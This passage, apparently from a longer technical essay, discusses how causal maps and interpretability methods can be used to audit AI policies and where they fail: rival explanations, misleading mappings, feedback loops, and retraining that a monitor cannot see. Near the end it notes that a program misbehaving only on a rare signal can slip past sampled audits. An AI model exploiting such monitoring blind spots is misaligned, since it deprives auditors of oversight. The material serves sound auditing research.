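The remedy is to merge only states that have the same effects. If the robot slows to 0.5 for both a forklift and a worker ahead, a single node for "something ahead" can represent both. An engineer can check a proposed node by producing the same coarse state in several ways and comparing the results. CausalXRL's unit counts would be worth checking this way because they count a nearly destroyed unit the same as an undamaged one.

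The robot's 50% and 80% logs also illustrate a more general problem. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that the conditions in which a coarse map is learned affect how well it holds in others. A node that merges unlike causes may appear to work until their proportions change.

Geiger and colleagues also give an example that succeeds. A small network of 13 variables takes two pairs of inputs and returns true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. A map with seven variables responds to interventions in the same way. Its variables are the four inputs, one node for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and the output. Each of the two middle nodes stands for two artificial neurons, and the map leaves out another four.

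They designed that network by hand. In a network that learned a similar task from examples, researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two middle nodes. They found the nodes only after describing the network's internal state with weighted combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, a step called "rotation". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating such nodes is a separate task, because a coarse model can agree with a detailed one under interventions without showing where the detailed one represents each coarse variable.

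### Different maps that fit the same log

Even with the right nodes, a log may not determine the arrows. Take three variables whose relationships involve some chance. Three different maps make the same prediction about the log, that X and Z are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same Y:

X → Y → Z

X ← Y ← Z

X ← Y → Z

The reason is that the probability of any combination of values can be written in three equal ways:

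P(x) P(y|x) P(z|y) = P(z) P(y|z) P(x|y) = P(y) P(x|y) P(z|y)

Each expression follows the arrows of one map. Statisticians call such maps observationally equivalent because no amount of passive logging can distinguish them. Creager and colleagues make the related point that a graph showing only which variables are independent allows several such factorisations, whereas a structural causal model specifies one.

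Suppose X is a low-battery reading, Y is the planner's "return to dock" flag and Z is the robot's turn. An engineer can find the right map by setting the flag by hand.

| Map | What changes when somebody forces Y |
|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Z only |
| X ← Y ← Z | X only |
| X ← Y → Z | Both X and Z |

The order of events can also rule out some maps, because a turn cannot cause an earlier reading. But a log that records only one entry per trip may not preserve that order.

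### Different explanations of one network

Researchers can force any internal value of a neural network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such interventions leave a single explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, a program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

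The team looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

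The 159 matches are more troubling than the 45,543 interpretations because they passed an intervention test, while the interpretations only had to be consistent with the circuit's ordinary activity. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An engineer who wants to edit the network would care where the algorithm is, but an auditor who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses might not.

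Larger networks had more possible explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

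These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### When the mapping does the work

A mapping between a network and an algorithm can be more complicated than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on its complexity, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

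- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, so no layer loses information.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If each input produces a distinct internal state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table that assigns each state the value the algorithm would have at that point. An intervention on that value can then select a state that leads to the required output. The mapping would match the algorithm perfectly without explaining how the network reaches its answers.

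The team also trained such mappings. In their language task, the model has to name the recipient in a sentence that introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other. To test a match, they run the model on two sentences, copy the supposed node's value from one run into the other, and check that the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. With a neural network as the mapping, the answer changed as predicted 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The mapping had apparently learned to do the task itself. A match like this fails the test of the scrambled control program.

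One reply is that testing on new cases exposes at least some false matches. The same paper reports that the mapping failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. Another is that simple mappings are harder to abuse. In the largest model tested, the score of a linear mapping, which only combines neurons by weighted sums, rose roughly in step with the model's real ability during training. The researchers take this as a hint that linear mappings are the better choice, but say they cannot justify that choice formally.

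Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. In their view, even a contorted mapping gives control over the system, and it is hard to ask for more than that when explaining one narrow behaviour. But people usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do next. For example, a child who judges whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way by actually comparing the pairs should also be able to do so with pairs of arrows. A mapping that is foreign to how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear mappings did help predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

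But linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a language model has an added neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Nothing in the model uses this neuron's output. Another internal direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

Suppose a neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The model writes "are" whenever the verb value is positive. A linear mapping can define a feature at 45° to both. Copying this feature from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence adds 3 to both the neuron and the verb direction. The verb value goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb, although gender has no effect on the verb in ordinary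 use.

Changing only the neuron would expose the error because the verb would stay singular. This is harder in a real model because nobody knows in advance which directions to separate. The researchers report finding such features in trained models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. The features in attribution graphs are less prone to this problem because they are trained to fit the model's activity, not to pass such a test.

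An auditor can guard against these errors by testing the mapping on new inputs, repeating the procedure on a network with random weights, and preferring simple mappings. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in their experiments. An auditor would struggle to justify rejecting a completely different explanation just because it needed one more node.

### Feedback loops

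Giving each variable a separate node for each time step removes loops like the one between ranged and heavy units in CausalXRL's map. But this "unrolling" makes the graph much larger. With 14 variables and arrows only from one step to the next, there can be up to 14 × 14 = 196 arrows between each pair of neighbouring steps. Twenty steps need 280 nodes and can have up to 3,724 arrows. If the rules stay the same at every step, a map can show just two neighbouring steps, and the reader can infer the rest.

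That shorter map doesn't show effects that build up over repeated decisions. Creager and colleagues describe a process in which people above a threshold receive something that raises their score, while people below it go without and fall further behind. Suppose a lender's program approves applicants with credit scores above 600, each approval raises a score by 10 points, and each refusal lowers it by 10. Two applicants start at 605 and 595. After five rounds, they have 655 and 545, and the gap has grown from 10 points to 110. The local map of every decision has the same arrow from score to approval, so an auditor who checked the decisions one by one would find nothing unusual. To see the growing gap, the auditor has to run the map through all five rounds and plot the scores.

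The interval between records matters too. Xie and colleagues, whose tool handles only variables that do not change over time, warn that a dataset's sampling rate may not match the rate at which the variables change, and that some effects are delayed. If a car's log has one entry per second, a cause and its effect may appear in the same entry, and the log then cannot show which way the arrow should point. If an effect takes a minute to appear, a map that links only neighbouring entries will miss it unless other recorded variables transmit the influence during that minute.

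### New situations and retrained policies

A map fitted to past decisions describes the situations that the past policy produced. If a lender has never approved anybody with a score below 600, its log doesn't show how such applicants would have repaid. The results of a new policy with a threshold of 550 would depend on those repayments. Creager and colleagues note that the old data may lack the outcomes of actions a new policy would take, so averaging over it gives a biased estimate.

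Replacing the policy's equation in a causal map, as with the robot made to ignore its battery, is a partial remedy. It works only if the other equations still hold and the log contains enough comparable cases. For applicants who score between 550 and 600, the lender would have to rely on an assumption or approve a few loans as an experiment.

Retraining causes a different problem because it can change the policy's own equation without any visible sign. If an update made the warehouse robot rely on its lamp instead of its battery gauge, a monitor comparing the robot's ordinary trips with the old map's predictions would raise no alarm. The company would have to repeat the lamp test to detect the change.

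Engineers could store a set of such interventions with the map and repeat them whenever the policy changes, as programmers do with software tests. A failed test would show that an arrow is out of date, but no test would cover an influence that nobody had thought of. Geiger and colleagues add that predicting what a system will do after further training requires knowing how it learns, which a map of its current computation doesn't show.

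### What an incomplete map can answer

These obstacles are most serious for someone who wants one complete and correct map of a policy. Many audits have a narrower aim, such as finding out whether a hiring program's decisions depend on an applicant's age. An auditor can do that by changing the age in saved applications and rerunning the program, without knowing the other arrows in the map.

Rival explanations may not matter for such a question either. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position in which an explanation only has to predict behaviour, or allow people to control it, well enough for its purpose. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. If every map that survives testing has an arrow from age to the decision, the auditor does not have to choose between them. If only some of them have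 that arrow, the auditor should look for an intervention whose predicted effect differs between the maps, as the effect of forcing Y did for the three maps of X, Y and Z.

An auditor can change one input and check whether the decision changes, but this test is better at finding an influence than ruling one out. If changing an applicant's age changes the decision in a single case, and the program has no randomness, the graph needs an arrow from age to the decision. To prove that there is no arrow, the auditor would have to vary the age under every combination of the other inputs. Ten other yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations.

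A random sample gives weaker assurance. If the auditor changes the age in 300 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes, the true rate is probably below 1%, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/300. That may be enough for a fault that does a little harm each time, but not for a program that misbehaves only in response to a rare signal, because the sample might not contain the signal. The auditor would then need some idea of what the signal is to build test cases that include it.
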